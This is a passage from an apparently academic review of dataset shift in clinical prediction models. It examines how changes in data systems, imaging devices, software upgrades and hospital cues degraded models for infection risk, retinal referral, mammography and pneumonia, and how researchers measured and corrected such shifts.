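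The split also depends on the order of the steps, as it did for the readmission models. Here the year changes first and the data system second, so any joint effect of the two counts as infrastructure shift. The reverse order would need live data from 2019–20, which the researchers did not have.

The AUROC differences are small compared with sampling error. The interval for the total drop runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and Ötles and colleagues describe the infrastructure part as not statistically significant. On stored records from 2018–19, the model's AUROC was 0.794, 0.016 higher than a year later, so an ordinary change of year had moved it by as much as the switch to live data did.

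The significance test may be too cautious for the infrastructure part. The researchers resampled each dataset independently, although both held the same patients. A patient who is hard to rank from stored records will usually be hard to rank from live data too, so much of the chance variation cancels when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9. If the two AUROCs vary together about as closely, the interval for the infrastructure part shrinks from roughly −0.03 to 0.06 to roughly 0.00 to 0.03. This rough estimate puts the result at the edge of significance. Resampling the patients in pairs would have accounted for the correlation directly.

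The Brier score worsened by much more than sampling error would explain. The reported interval for the change, 0.016 to 0.110, excludes zero, though its upper end looks too high given how narrow the intervals around the two scores are.

### What differed in the live data

The two 2020–21 datasets contain the same stays, so the patients, their outcomes and the infection rate are identical, and only the recorded features differ. Infrastructure shift is therefore a measurement shift. Like the thermometer that read high, it can change P(X) and P(Y|X) together. For example, doctors often cancel or change a medication order after entering it, so live data that include every order would show some patients on drugs they never took.

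Of the 8,070 features, 77% differed between the two systems on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Because many of these features hardly affect the score, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live features at a time with the stored values for the same patients and recalculated the AUROC. They did this for the first half of the live year, when the AUROC on live data was 0.769.

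| Features replaced with stored values | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications before this stay | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications during this stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Ward locations | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Diagnoses before this stay | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The largest gain came from past medications, even though one would expect these to be settled by the time a patient is admitted. The research database received new entries a day to a week late, so the researchers had to fill the most recent part of each 90-day history from the live system. They also used codes for earlier admissions, and those codes could still change. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers give no intervals for the changes in performance, and half a year contains few infections.

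Some of the causes were easy to fix. The two systems received the same ward locations but processed them differently, and using the same code in both could remove that difference. Other causes come from the way hospitals keep records. For example, a flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. For medications, the researchers switched from orders to records of doses given, which arrive later but change less.

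Missed runs of the live system were a simpler cause of the most extreme disagreements. The two scores differed by at least 0.5 in 46 stays, and in 41 of those the live system had failed to run on many days.

### What differed between the years

"Temporal shift" means only that two datasets come from different times, so identifying the formal type of shift requires further evidence. The Brier scores provide some. Fewer than 1% of patients were infected, so even the worst possible predictions for them could add no more than 0.007 to the Brier score. Most of the 0.023 rise must have come from higher risk scores among uninfected patients. The model was the same, so these patients' recorded features must have changed. This rules out pure label shift, under which the features of uninfected patients would have the same distribution in both years.

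Ötles and colleagues also compared the features directly and found significant differences between the years in 116 of them, mostly medications and ward locations. During the pandemic the hospital opened new COVID-19 units, and fewer patients came to its existing ones. Some of the change may also come from how the researchers selected patients. For 2019–20 they used admission codes, but for 2020–21 they used the hospital's live census, and they kept that selection when they rescored the stays. Any effect of this change in selection therefore counts as temporal shift.

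P(Y|X) may also have changed. Ötles and colleagues suggest that stricter precautions against contact reduced the spread of *C. difficile* inside the hospital, so more of the infections recorded as hospital-acquired came from outside. They argue that these are easier to predict because the model only has to recognise who is susceptible, not who has also been exposed. If they are right, a patient on a ward with many infected neighbours was at less risk than the same patient would have been a year earlier, which is concept shift. Their evidence is that the AUROC was generally higher during the pandemic than before it, but other explanations fit this result equally well. A better test would compare infection rates at the same predicted risk in the two sets of stored records, though with 157 and 188 infections it would detect only large changes.

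The predicted risks were far too high in both years, so it is hard to agree with Ötles and colleagues that calibration was "fair". A model that gave every patient a 0.7% risk would have a Brier score of about 0.007. The researchers used each patient's highest daily prediction, and a Brier score of 0.163 implies that patients who never became infected typically had a highest predicted risk of around 40%. Such predictions can be used to rank patients, but not as probabilities.

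Even when a model is used only for ranking, a rise in its scores matters if the hospital uses a fixed alert threshold. A follow-up by Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues (2022), *Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile*, gives the model's sensitivity and specificity at one such threshold. These imply that the model would have flagged about 940 stays in the stored records of 2019–20, 34 of them with an infection, and about 1,370 stays in the live year, 36 of them with an infection. Staff would have noticed that increase in alerts far sooner than the 0.011 drop in AUROC.

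### Silent deployments at other hospitals

Kamineni and colleagues also tested a model of the same design at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the AUROC was 0.744 on stored records from 2019 and 0.748 on live data from 2021. They conclude that the models at both hospitals were robust to shifts, but the Massachusetts intervals are wide enough to allow for a change of several hundredths in either direction. The researchers also did not rescore the live patients there from stored records, so a gain over time could have offset a loss from using live data, as it partly did in Michigan.

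Newer studies mostly have the same gap. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compared two models in London that estimate how many patients will need intensive care after planned surgery. The larger model also used booking forms and preoperative assessments. On stored records from 2023, its typical error at the largest site was 0.98 beds a day, compared with 1.10 for the smaller model. During three weeks of silent running in 2024, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, with an error of 1.37 compared with 1.28.

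The likely reason is that the forms were 85–95% complete in the stored records but only 45–55% complete live. This changes what a blank means, as with the lactate tests discussed earlier. In the stored records, 7.4% of patients with no destination recorded at their preoperative assessment went to intensive care, compared with 16.6% of all patients. Staff had presumably left the destination blank because they saw no need to plan for intensive care. In live data, many blanks mean only that nobody has filled in the form yet, so the risk for those patients should be closer to the average.

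Hunter and colleagues attribute the weaker live results to incomplete data rather than change over time, citing stable performance over eight months of stored records. That is reasonable evidence, but the live period had only 710 patients, and the share who needed intensive care was 11.4%, down from 16.5% in the stored test data. They could measure how much of the drop disappears once the forms are complete by extracting those patients' records again now and rescoring them.

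Other researchers have named possible causes without separating their effects. *DEPLOYR* describes software for running models inside the medical record and reports silent tests of 12 models that predict laboratory results. The models' AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data, and the paper lists drift, unavailable data and imperfect matching between the two data sources as possible reasons. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. The system did worse in a silent run from May to July 2025 than on older notes. The researchers attribute this to changes in documentation and case mix, which may be right, but a before-and-after comparison alone cannot confirm that explanation.

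Performance does not always drop when a model moves to live data. A model that predicts length of stay for children with heart disease performed about as well during six months of silent use in 2024 as it had in testing, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

A gap between stored and live results can also come from leakage. At Duke University, a model for sepsis in children had an AUROC of 0.937 on stored records from a later period than its training data. In a silent trial, it then produced about 30 alarms a day instead of the expected 2, as Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023) report in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*. The developers had cut off the stored records of children with sepsis at the moment they met the definition, which shortened their average record from 460 hours to 40, compared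 with 77 hours for children without sepsis. The model had learned to associate short records with sepsis, and every newly arrived child has a short record. When the developers removed the processing step that revealed record length, the AUROC on stored records fell to 0.782.

Under the Michigan subtraction, Duke's problem would count as infrastructure shift, because the same children would get different scores from the two kinds of record. Rescoring shows that the data system caused a difference, but not which version of the data is misleading. At Duke, it was the stored records. Some of Michigan's 0.016 could likewise come from inflated results on stored records, which contain corrections that nobody could have seen in time.

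### When rescoring is possible

The methods used on the readmission models compare two groups of patients. If a medication is more common in one group, these methods can measure how much that matters, but they cannot show whether doctors prescribed it more often or a query counted it differently. Rescoring the same patients rules out a difference in prescribing. Replacing one group of features at a time then narrows down which features were counted differently.

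Comparing stored and live data works only if the same patients exist in both forms. A hospital has to save the inputs the model received at the time, since later corrections overwrite them. Ötles and colleagues recommend keeping a history of what the database contained at every moment. Waiting before extracting the stored version also helps, because most corrections at Michigan came within 30 days of discharge.

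This method cannisolate the temporal part, because the 2019 admissions cannot be repeated under 2020 conditions. It usually cannot isolate the effect of a move between hospitals either, because few patients have the same illness recorded at both. For a model that reads images, the equivalent test would require scanning each patient on both machines.

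## Eye scans and mammograms from a different machine

Hospitals seldom scan a patient on two machines just to compare them, but two imaging failures come close to showing what that would reveal. In London, a model that reads eye scans gave the wrong referral for nearly half of patients when the scans came from another manufacturer's device. In north-east Scotland, a breast-screening model began flagging about three times as many women after a software upgrade to the mammography machines.

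### A retinal model on a second scanner

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a model developed at Moorfields Eye Hospital that reads an OCT scan and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

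The model has two stages. A segmentation network turns the raw scan into a tissue map with 15 classes covering normal anatomy, signs of disease and image artefacts. A classification network then takes only this map as input and outputs a referral recommendation. The researchers trained the first stage on 877 scans from a Topcon device, with tissues outlined by hand on about three of the 128 slices in each. They trained the second stage on the tissue maps of 14,884 scans with known referral decisions.

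The model made the wrong recommendation for 55 of 997 new patients (5.5%), judged against correct recommendations that the researchers worked out from later clinical records. The two best of eight experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of the same patients when they saw only the scans. The researchers then tried the model on 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Spectralis device, whose images look quite different, and it was wrong for 46.6% of them. The model's first stage had labelled the unfamiliar structures as extra retinal layers.

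To repair the model, De Fauw and colleagues outlined tissues on 152 more Spectralis scans and retrained the first stage on these and the original 877. They did not change the second stage or give it any new referral decisions. Errors among the same 116 patients fell to four.

| Scanner | Test set | Error before retraining | Scans added | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon (original) | 997 patients | 5.5% | | |
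| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 patients | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 scans | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

This is strong evidence of a measurement shift. The patients, their diseases and the correct referrals were identical in both Spectralis tests, so a different mix of patients cannot explain why 50 errors disappeared. The second stage also worked well on the new device without retraining, so the relation between tissue and referral carried over.

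We can be less sure that the repaired model is as good on the Spectralis as on the Topcon. Its 3.4% error rate on the Spectralis comes from only 116 patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 9%. These patients may also have been easier to assess. Five retina specialists who saw their scans and notes were wrong for only 1.7% to 3.4% of them. On the original patients, no expert with the same information did significantly better than the model's 5.5% error rate. On the Cirrus, errors fell from ten to six, but these numbers are too small to judge the repair with much confidence.

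Splitting the model in two did not make it more accurate on the original device, where a single network trained to go straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%. The advantage is that a new device requires new tissue outlines but not thousands of new referral decisions. Another approach is to train on several devices from the start. *Deep learning based retinal hard exudates quantification of optical coherence tomography* describes a model trained on scans from three OCT devices to outline deposits in the retina. It reports device-agnostic performance, but this does not establish how well the model would perform on a fourth device.

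### A mammography software upgrade

Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial model made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past examinations from a regional breast-screening service. The examinations took place between April 2016 and March 2019 on five Hologic machines of the same model. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold.

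Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the company's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of them, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The threshold came from an evaluation of 275,900 mammograms, later published as *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023). Mia's training had included images from Hologic machines, but nobody had evaluated Mia on this particular Hologic model.

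Kheiron then used some of the local examinations to choose a new threshold, 0.2938. At that threshold, the recall rate jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, and Mia had not changed.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 45,660 | 10,256 |
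| Cancers found at screening | 384 (0.84%) | 66 (0.64%) |
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Share of these cancers the first reader caught | 85.4% | 87.9% |

Label shift cannot explain the jump in the recall rate, which rose by more than ten percentage points. If the images of women with cancer, and of women without it, had looked the same as before, only an increase in cancers could have raised the recall rate, and the cancer rate would have had to rise by at least as many points. The rate of cancers found at screening was slightly lower after the upgrade. Most of the additional recalls must therefore have been women without cancer whose images now received higher scores, so P(X|Y) had changed.

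A change in the women attending is also unlikely. It would have had to happen at each machine just as that machine's software changed, and human readers, who saw the same images, recalled women at about the same rate as before. The evidence for a measurement shift is therefore strong, although it comes from timing rather than a direct comparison. Processing the same raw exposures with both software versions would provide that comparison, as Michigan's rescoring did, and could also show which part of the upgrade mattered.

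Kheiron eventually set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. With these thresholds, on the 45,444 examinations outside the calibration set, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first human reader had recalled 5.4% and caught 261. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were diagnosed only between screening rounds.

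The problem persists. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices, with both a general threshold and device-specific ones, and found the variation stated in its title. In the United Kingdom, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used routine quality-control images to count differences in acquisition and processing between machines. Such an audit could warn a screening service about a mismatch before it affects any patient's score.

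### Why "covariate shift" can mislead

A new scanner directly changes P(X|Y), the distribution of images given disease status, because the disease exists first and the machine turns it into pixels. Researchers often call this covariate shift, since the images change and the disease does not. But covariate shift also requires that identical images carry the same risk whichever machine produced them, and a change of scanner does not guarantee that.

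*Causality matters in medical imaging* uses the term "acquisition shift" for changes in images that come from using a different machine. The paper separates this from manifestation shift, where the disease itself looks different in the body, and from annotation shift, where centres label the same image differently. The distinction is useful because better image processing may undo an acquisition shift but cannot undo a change in the disease or in the labels.

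Suppose a software upgrade makes mammograms sharper. A crisp white speck may have been a calcium deposit worth investigating under the old version, but harmless tissue may look just as crisp under the new one. The same pixels now indicate a lower risk, so P(Y|X) has changed, which is concept shift. The Scottish figures suggest something similar for Mia's scores. If Mia caught about nine in ten of the cancers found at screening under both versions, then roughly 7% of the women it flagged before the upgrade had one of these cancers, compared with about 2% afterwards. This is only indirect evidence about P(Y|X), because a score reduces a whole image to one number.

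Noise, contrast and sharpness can reveal which machine or hospital produced an image. If they always do, no new image matches any old one, and the development data contain no information about the risk for the new images. It then makes little sense to ask whether that risk has stayed the same. Importance weighting cannot help, because there are no old images like the new ones to weight more heavily. In the decomposition used for the readmission models, the shared distribution would be empty.

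"Measurement shift" is the safer name for both cases. A hospital that hears "covariate shift" may reweight its old images or look for a change in its patients, when it needs to correct the images or the scores.

### Restoring the old distribution of scores

Recalibrating Mia required cases with known outcomes. Its calibration set included 200 confirmed cancers and 4,000 women confirmed as cancer-free at a screening three years later, and the researchers had to supply 35 more cancer cases from after the upgrade. A screening service cannot wait three years for confirmed outcomes each time a machine changes.

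Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a method that needs no outcomes, which they call unsupervised prediction alignment. (Kheiron employed some of them, but they tested the method on a standard image classifier rather than on Mia.) It takes the model's scores on a reference set from the old machine and on a sample from the new one, and works out the cumulative distribution of each, F_old and F_new. A new score s then becomes:

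aligned score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

The mapping replaces each new score with the old score at the same percentile. If 90% of scores were below 0.27 on the old machine and 90% are below 0.43 on the new one, a score of 0.43 becomes 0.27. The old threshold then flags the same share of patients as before. The mapping keeps patients in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC.

The researchers set the model's threshold on 3,221 cases from a Hologic scanner so that sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) equalled specificity (the share of cancer-free images not flagged). They applied the model to images from three other manufacturers' scanners. For each manufacturer, they used 1,000 cases to fit the alignment and 2,500 different ones to test it. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a score of 0 is no better than guessing.

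| Scanner | Cases available | Youden's index before | Youden's index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE, UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment improved the index only for the Giotto scanner. For the other two, it restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms without improving classification overall. The Giotto images also came from a different country, so the scanner was not the only difference.

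As few as 250 new cases restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening images from the original scanner. Sensitivity and specificity diverged immediately, then quickly converged as the method refitted itself each week to the previous two weeks of scores. The simulation resembles what happened in Scotland, but a real upgrade may also change images in other ways.

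Roschewitz and colleagues point out that alignment cannot repair a model that has lost its ability to rank patients. Alignment would probably have done little for the retinal model on Spectralis scans, because the model's first stage had misidentified the tissue.

The method also assumes that prevalence is roughly the same on both machines. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients at the old hospital have a disease, and the model flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, 180 in total. A new hospital has an identical scanner, but 300 of its 1,000 patients have the disease. Without alignment, the model would flag 270 of them and 70 healthy patients, 340 in total. Alignment treats the extra high scores as an effect of the machine and lowers them until the model flags only 180 patients. Even if all 180 have the disease, the model misses at least 120 of the 300, so its sensitivity falls from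 90% to at most 60%.

In breast screening, a change in prevalence alone poses little danger, because so few women have cancer that even doubling the rate should barely change the distribution of scores. A change in which women attend could matter more. If they are older and at higher risk, some of their scores should be higher, and alignment would remove that difference too. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest matching the reference set to the new prevalence if it is known, monitoring patient characteristics, and waiting a few days before correcting the scores to allow time to look for other causes.

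### Identifying the type of shift without outcomes

Two of these researchers, Mélanie Roschewitz and Ben Glocker, later worked with others to automate part of that check. In 2025, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, presented a method that sorts a shift into prevalence shift, covariate shift or both. By prevalence shift they mean label shift. The method needs a reference set with known outcomes but no outcomes for the new images:

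1. Compare the model's scores on the new images with those on the reference set. Separately, compare the images themselves, using a second network that reduces each one to a short list of numbers. If neither comparison finds a significant difference, report no shift.
2. Estimate the prevalence among the new images from the model's scores.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has this prevalence.
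4. Compare the images again. If the difference has disappeared, report prevalence shift.
5. If the images still differ, covariate shift is present. Compare the scores again. If they differed before the resampling but now match, report both kinds of shift, and otherwise report covariate shift alone.

The method makes both comparisons because they detect different things. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the score comparison detected every prevalence shift and 75% of scanner shifts, but only 5% of changes in the proportion of women. The image comparison detected all the scanner and sex shifts but only 65% of prevalence shifts. It uses the second network, which was trained on unlabelled everyday photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues argue that this kind of network keeps general image features that a pneumonia model would discard.

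They tested the method on Spanish chest X-rays from two scanners, US mammograms from six, and retinal photographs from the United States, India and France. They created the shifts by resampling, for example by raising the share of X-rays with pneumonia from 4% to 20%, or one scanner's share from 42% to 75%. With 500 test images, the method correctly identified 91% of the prevalence shifts. A longer version of the study, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), adds another chest X-ray dataset. It reports that the method correctly identified 89% of scanner and site shifts with 500 images (250 four-image examinations for mammograms) and 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000.

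These are good results for a problem that, as the fever example showed, has no general solution without outcomes. Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same, so correcting P(Y) should make the images match again. If they still don't match, and the estimated prevalence was right, P(X|Y) has changed. The method reports this change as covariate shift, which assumes that P(Y|X) stayed the same, but it cannot check that assumption without outcomes.

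The estimate of prevalence is the weakest step. A reviewer of the 2025 paper objected that, without labels, a real change in prevalence is hard to distinguish from poor generalisation by the model. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why they compare images as well as scores. Their reply seems only partly convincing, because many healthy women received high scores after the Scottish upgrade, and an estimate based on label shift could count them as additional cancers. Resampling the reference set to include more cancers might then make the scores match while the images still differed, and the method would report a mixed shift even though cancer had not become more common.

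The tests do not settle this, because nearly all the new images came from scanners or sites already in the reference set, just in different proportions. "Covariate shift" describes this change fairly accurately, since the old and new images overlap. It less accurately describes a switch to a machine new to the model, which is when a hospital would most want the answer. Another reviewer noted that the paper did not test whether knowing the type of shift leads to a better correction.

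The method also cannot detect a change in how doctors assign the diagnosis. If a hospital adopted a broader definition of pneumonia while its patients and scanners stayed the same, neither the images nor the scores would change, so the method would detect no shift.

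## Pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from hospitals with different disease rates

In 2018, researchers trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems. Pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common in one system's images as in the other's. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third. A change in prevalence alone cannot explain this drop, because it would not lower an AUROC.

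### Three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 frontal X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland and a patient network at Indiana University. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports for Mount Sinai and the NIH, and human curators did so for Indiana.

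| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 42,396 | 112,120 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 12,904 | 30,805 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 63 | 47 | 50 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 34.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| X-rays labelled as consolidation | 59.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% |

Consolidation means that fluid or other material has filled part of the lung, which is the typical sign of pneumonia on an X-ray.

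The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at both NIH and Mount Sinai for testing and used all the Indiana images as an external test. The table gives each network's AUROC for pneumonia.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
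| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single system did significantly worse at the other one. Their smaller drops in Indiana were not significant, and Zech and colleagues call their performance there "equivalent". That seems too generous, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the 95% interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

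The network in the bottom row, trained on both systems, scored 0.931 on their images together but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two systems' images separately. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either of the other networks, although the intervals overlap. The Indiana result was therefore respectable, and it is the 0.931 that needs explaining.

### What a change in prevalence can and cannot do

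To see why label shift cannot change the AUROC, let f be a fixed model's score, X₁ the image of a random patient with pneumonia and X₀ the image of a random patient without it. The proof takes two lines:

1. AUROC = P(f(X₁) > f(X₀)), counting ties as half, where X₁ comes from P(X|Y=1) and X₀ from P(X|Y=0).
2. Label shift changes P(Y) but neither of these distributions, and f is fixed, so the AUROC stays the same.

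Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold don't change, for the same reason. Calibration changes, and so does the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. For example, Zech and colleagues set the NIH network's threshold separately at each hospital to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. The network's specificity was 25% at NIH and 21% at Mount Sinai, but its positive predictive value was 1.5% at NIH and 40% at Mount Sinai. The difference in prevalence accounts for almost all of that gap.

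Pure label shift doesn't change the expected AUROC, so a drop larger than sampling error rules it out. The Mount Sinai network had such a drop, from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Correcting the prior odds could have improved its calibration there but would have left its AUROC at 0.717.

### Ranking patients by hospital

The AUROC on the combined images is high because most of the comparisons are between patients from different hospitals. Based on the published figures, about 74% of pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would get all of those pairs right and the 1.5% of opposite pairs wrong. It would have to guess on the remaining 24.5%, where both patients come from the same hospital. Its AUROC would be 0.74 + 0.245/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested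 this rule and got 0.861.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how well each network ranked that 74% of pairs. The network trained on both systems must have ranked about 98% or more of them correctly. The Mount Sinai network ranked about 90% correctly and the NIH network about 80%. Neither of these two could have learned which hospital had more pneumonia, so their success probably reflects sicker patients at Mount Sinai or other differences in the images. Training on both systems improved the ranking between hospitals but hardly changed it within either one, as we would expect if the network had learned to recognise the hospital.

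A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but the tokens were not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

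Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

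Lasko and colleagues object to calling the use of such cues cheating, since radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why. That is fair for ranking patients across both hospitals, where the cue is informative. But a doctor at Mount Sinai is comparing Mount Sinai patients, who all share the same hospital cue, so it can't help distinguish them. The cue can also mislead at a new hospital. If the new hospital's images resembled Mount Sinai's but only 1% of its patients had pneumonia, the same image features would indicate a much lower risk, which is concept shift. If its images resembled neither hospital's, the development data could not show what its cues meant.

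### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues then tested whether differences in prevalence cause a network to rely on which hospital an X-ray came from. They created five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept overall prevalence at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below shows the AUROC from predicting pneumonia using only each patient's hospital, calculated the same way as the 0.86 above.

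| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network's AUROC, both hospitals | Network's AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the strongest evidence in the study. P(Y) was the same in all five datasets, so label shift cannot explain the differences. The datasets differed in which hospital the pneumonia images came from, and therefore in P(X|Y). The internal AUROC rose as the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, regardless of which hospital had more of it.

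The evidence that these cues also made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. All four unbalanced networks did worse there than the balanced one, but with only 39 cases, even the lowest-scoring network's interval (0.552–0.730) overlaps the balanced network's (0.645–0.819).

### Hospital cues in newer studies

Neural networks can recognise the source of an X-ray even after the obvious markings are removed. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to tell which of four public collections an X-ray came from. They converted the images to a common format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners with black patches. Their best network scored about 99%, compared with 25% for guessing. It did almost as well with only the heart and lung tissue visible, and scored 89% on outlines of the organs alone. The outlines may reflect differences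 in the patients' age or build as well as in the equipment.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which of these four collections an image came from. They then measured how well diagnostic networks transferred between collections, using the average AUROC over six labels, including pneumonia. A network trained on the NIH collection scored 0.921 on new NIH images but 0.723, 0.652 and 0.516 on the other three collections.

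These results show that poor transfer persists, but the size of the drops is hard to interpret because each network was trained only once and results varied widely between network designs. Of two networks trained on Stanford's collection, one improved from 0.816 to 0.880 on Spanish images, while the other fell from 0.831 to 0.543. Networks trained on a Boston collection did little better than chance on Stanford's, although the same software had labelled both. Performance that poor could reflect a mismatch in image processing, which is worth ruling out.

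Being able to identify the hospital also does not prove that a diagnostic network uses this information. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about brain scans, using untrained networks and raw images as controls. If the site can be identified from those, identifying it from a trained network's output is weak evidence of what training added.

Removing information about the hospital may not improve diagnosis either. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, trained a network to make its image features less informative about their source. A simple classifier's accuracy at telling two collections apart fell from 99% to 85%. The average AUROC for pneumonia on a third dataset also fell, from 0.780 to 0.724, and results varied much more between training runs. This is weak evidence about transfer, because there were only three runs and the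 third dataset came from a public competition rather than a single hospital.

Better evidence comes from altering the training data and measuring how the errors change, as Zech and colleagues did. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (2026) does this with microscope slides of two types of lung cancer. Adding training slides of only one type from a medical centre nearly eliminated errors on that type at the centre but increased errors on the other type there, in all three network designs. The networks had apparently learned to associate the look of the centre's slides with the only diagnosis they had seen from it.

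### When label shift is plausible

Label shift is most plausible when the disease causes the features. Pneumonia produces white areas on an X-ray, and there is no obvious reason for an individual case to look different if the disease becomes more common. In prognosis, the features usually come before the outcome. A patient's age and cholesterol help determine the risk of a later heart attack, so a hospital with older patients is more likely to have covariate shift.

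van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turns this into a prediction about validation results. He defines a change in case mix as a change in the distribution of the cause, with the mechanism that produces the effect left unchanged.

| What causes what | Typical use | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features cause the outcome | Prognosis | P(X), and usually the AUROC | P(Y\|X), and the calibration of a model that predicts every risk correctly |
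| Outcome causes the features | Diagnosis | P(Y), and calibration | P(X\|Y), and the AUROC |
| A third factor causes both | Yellow fingers as a sign of lung cancer | The third factor, and usually both measures | Neither P(Y\|X) nor P(X\|Y) |

In a simulated diagnosis example, prevalence is 20% in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in hospital. The single feature is normally distributed, with a mean one standard deviation higher in patients with the disease, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 in all three settings. A model calibrated for screening would underestimate risk in the other two.

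Stable calibration and a stable AUROC together are less reassuring than they sound, because the settings may hardly have differed. Van Amsterdam argues that a diagnostic model has passed a harder test if its AUROC holds while its calibration changes.

He checked the theory against a published review of 1,382 models for cardiovascular disease. For each external validation, he calculated the relative change in discrimination:

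δ = [(new AUROC − 0.5) − (old AUROC − 0.5)] / (old AUROC − 0.5)

By this measure, the Mount Sinai pneumonia network lost 28% of its discrimination at NIH. As the theory implies, δ varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with a variance 8.2 times as large (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1).

The result fits the theory, but the test was limited. Only 342 of the models had the necessary data, and only 11 of those were diagnostic, with 16 validations between them. The interval was calculated with a standard test that treats validations as independent, although many are of the same model. The review had no usable data on calibration, so half of the theory remains untested. Prognostic models may also vary more for unrelated reasons, such as differences in treatment or length of follow-up.

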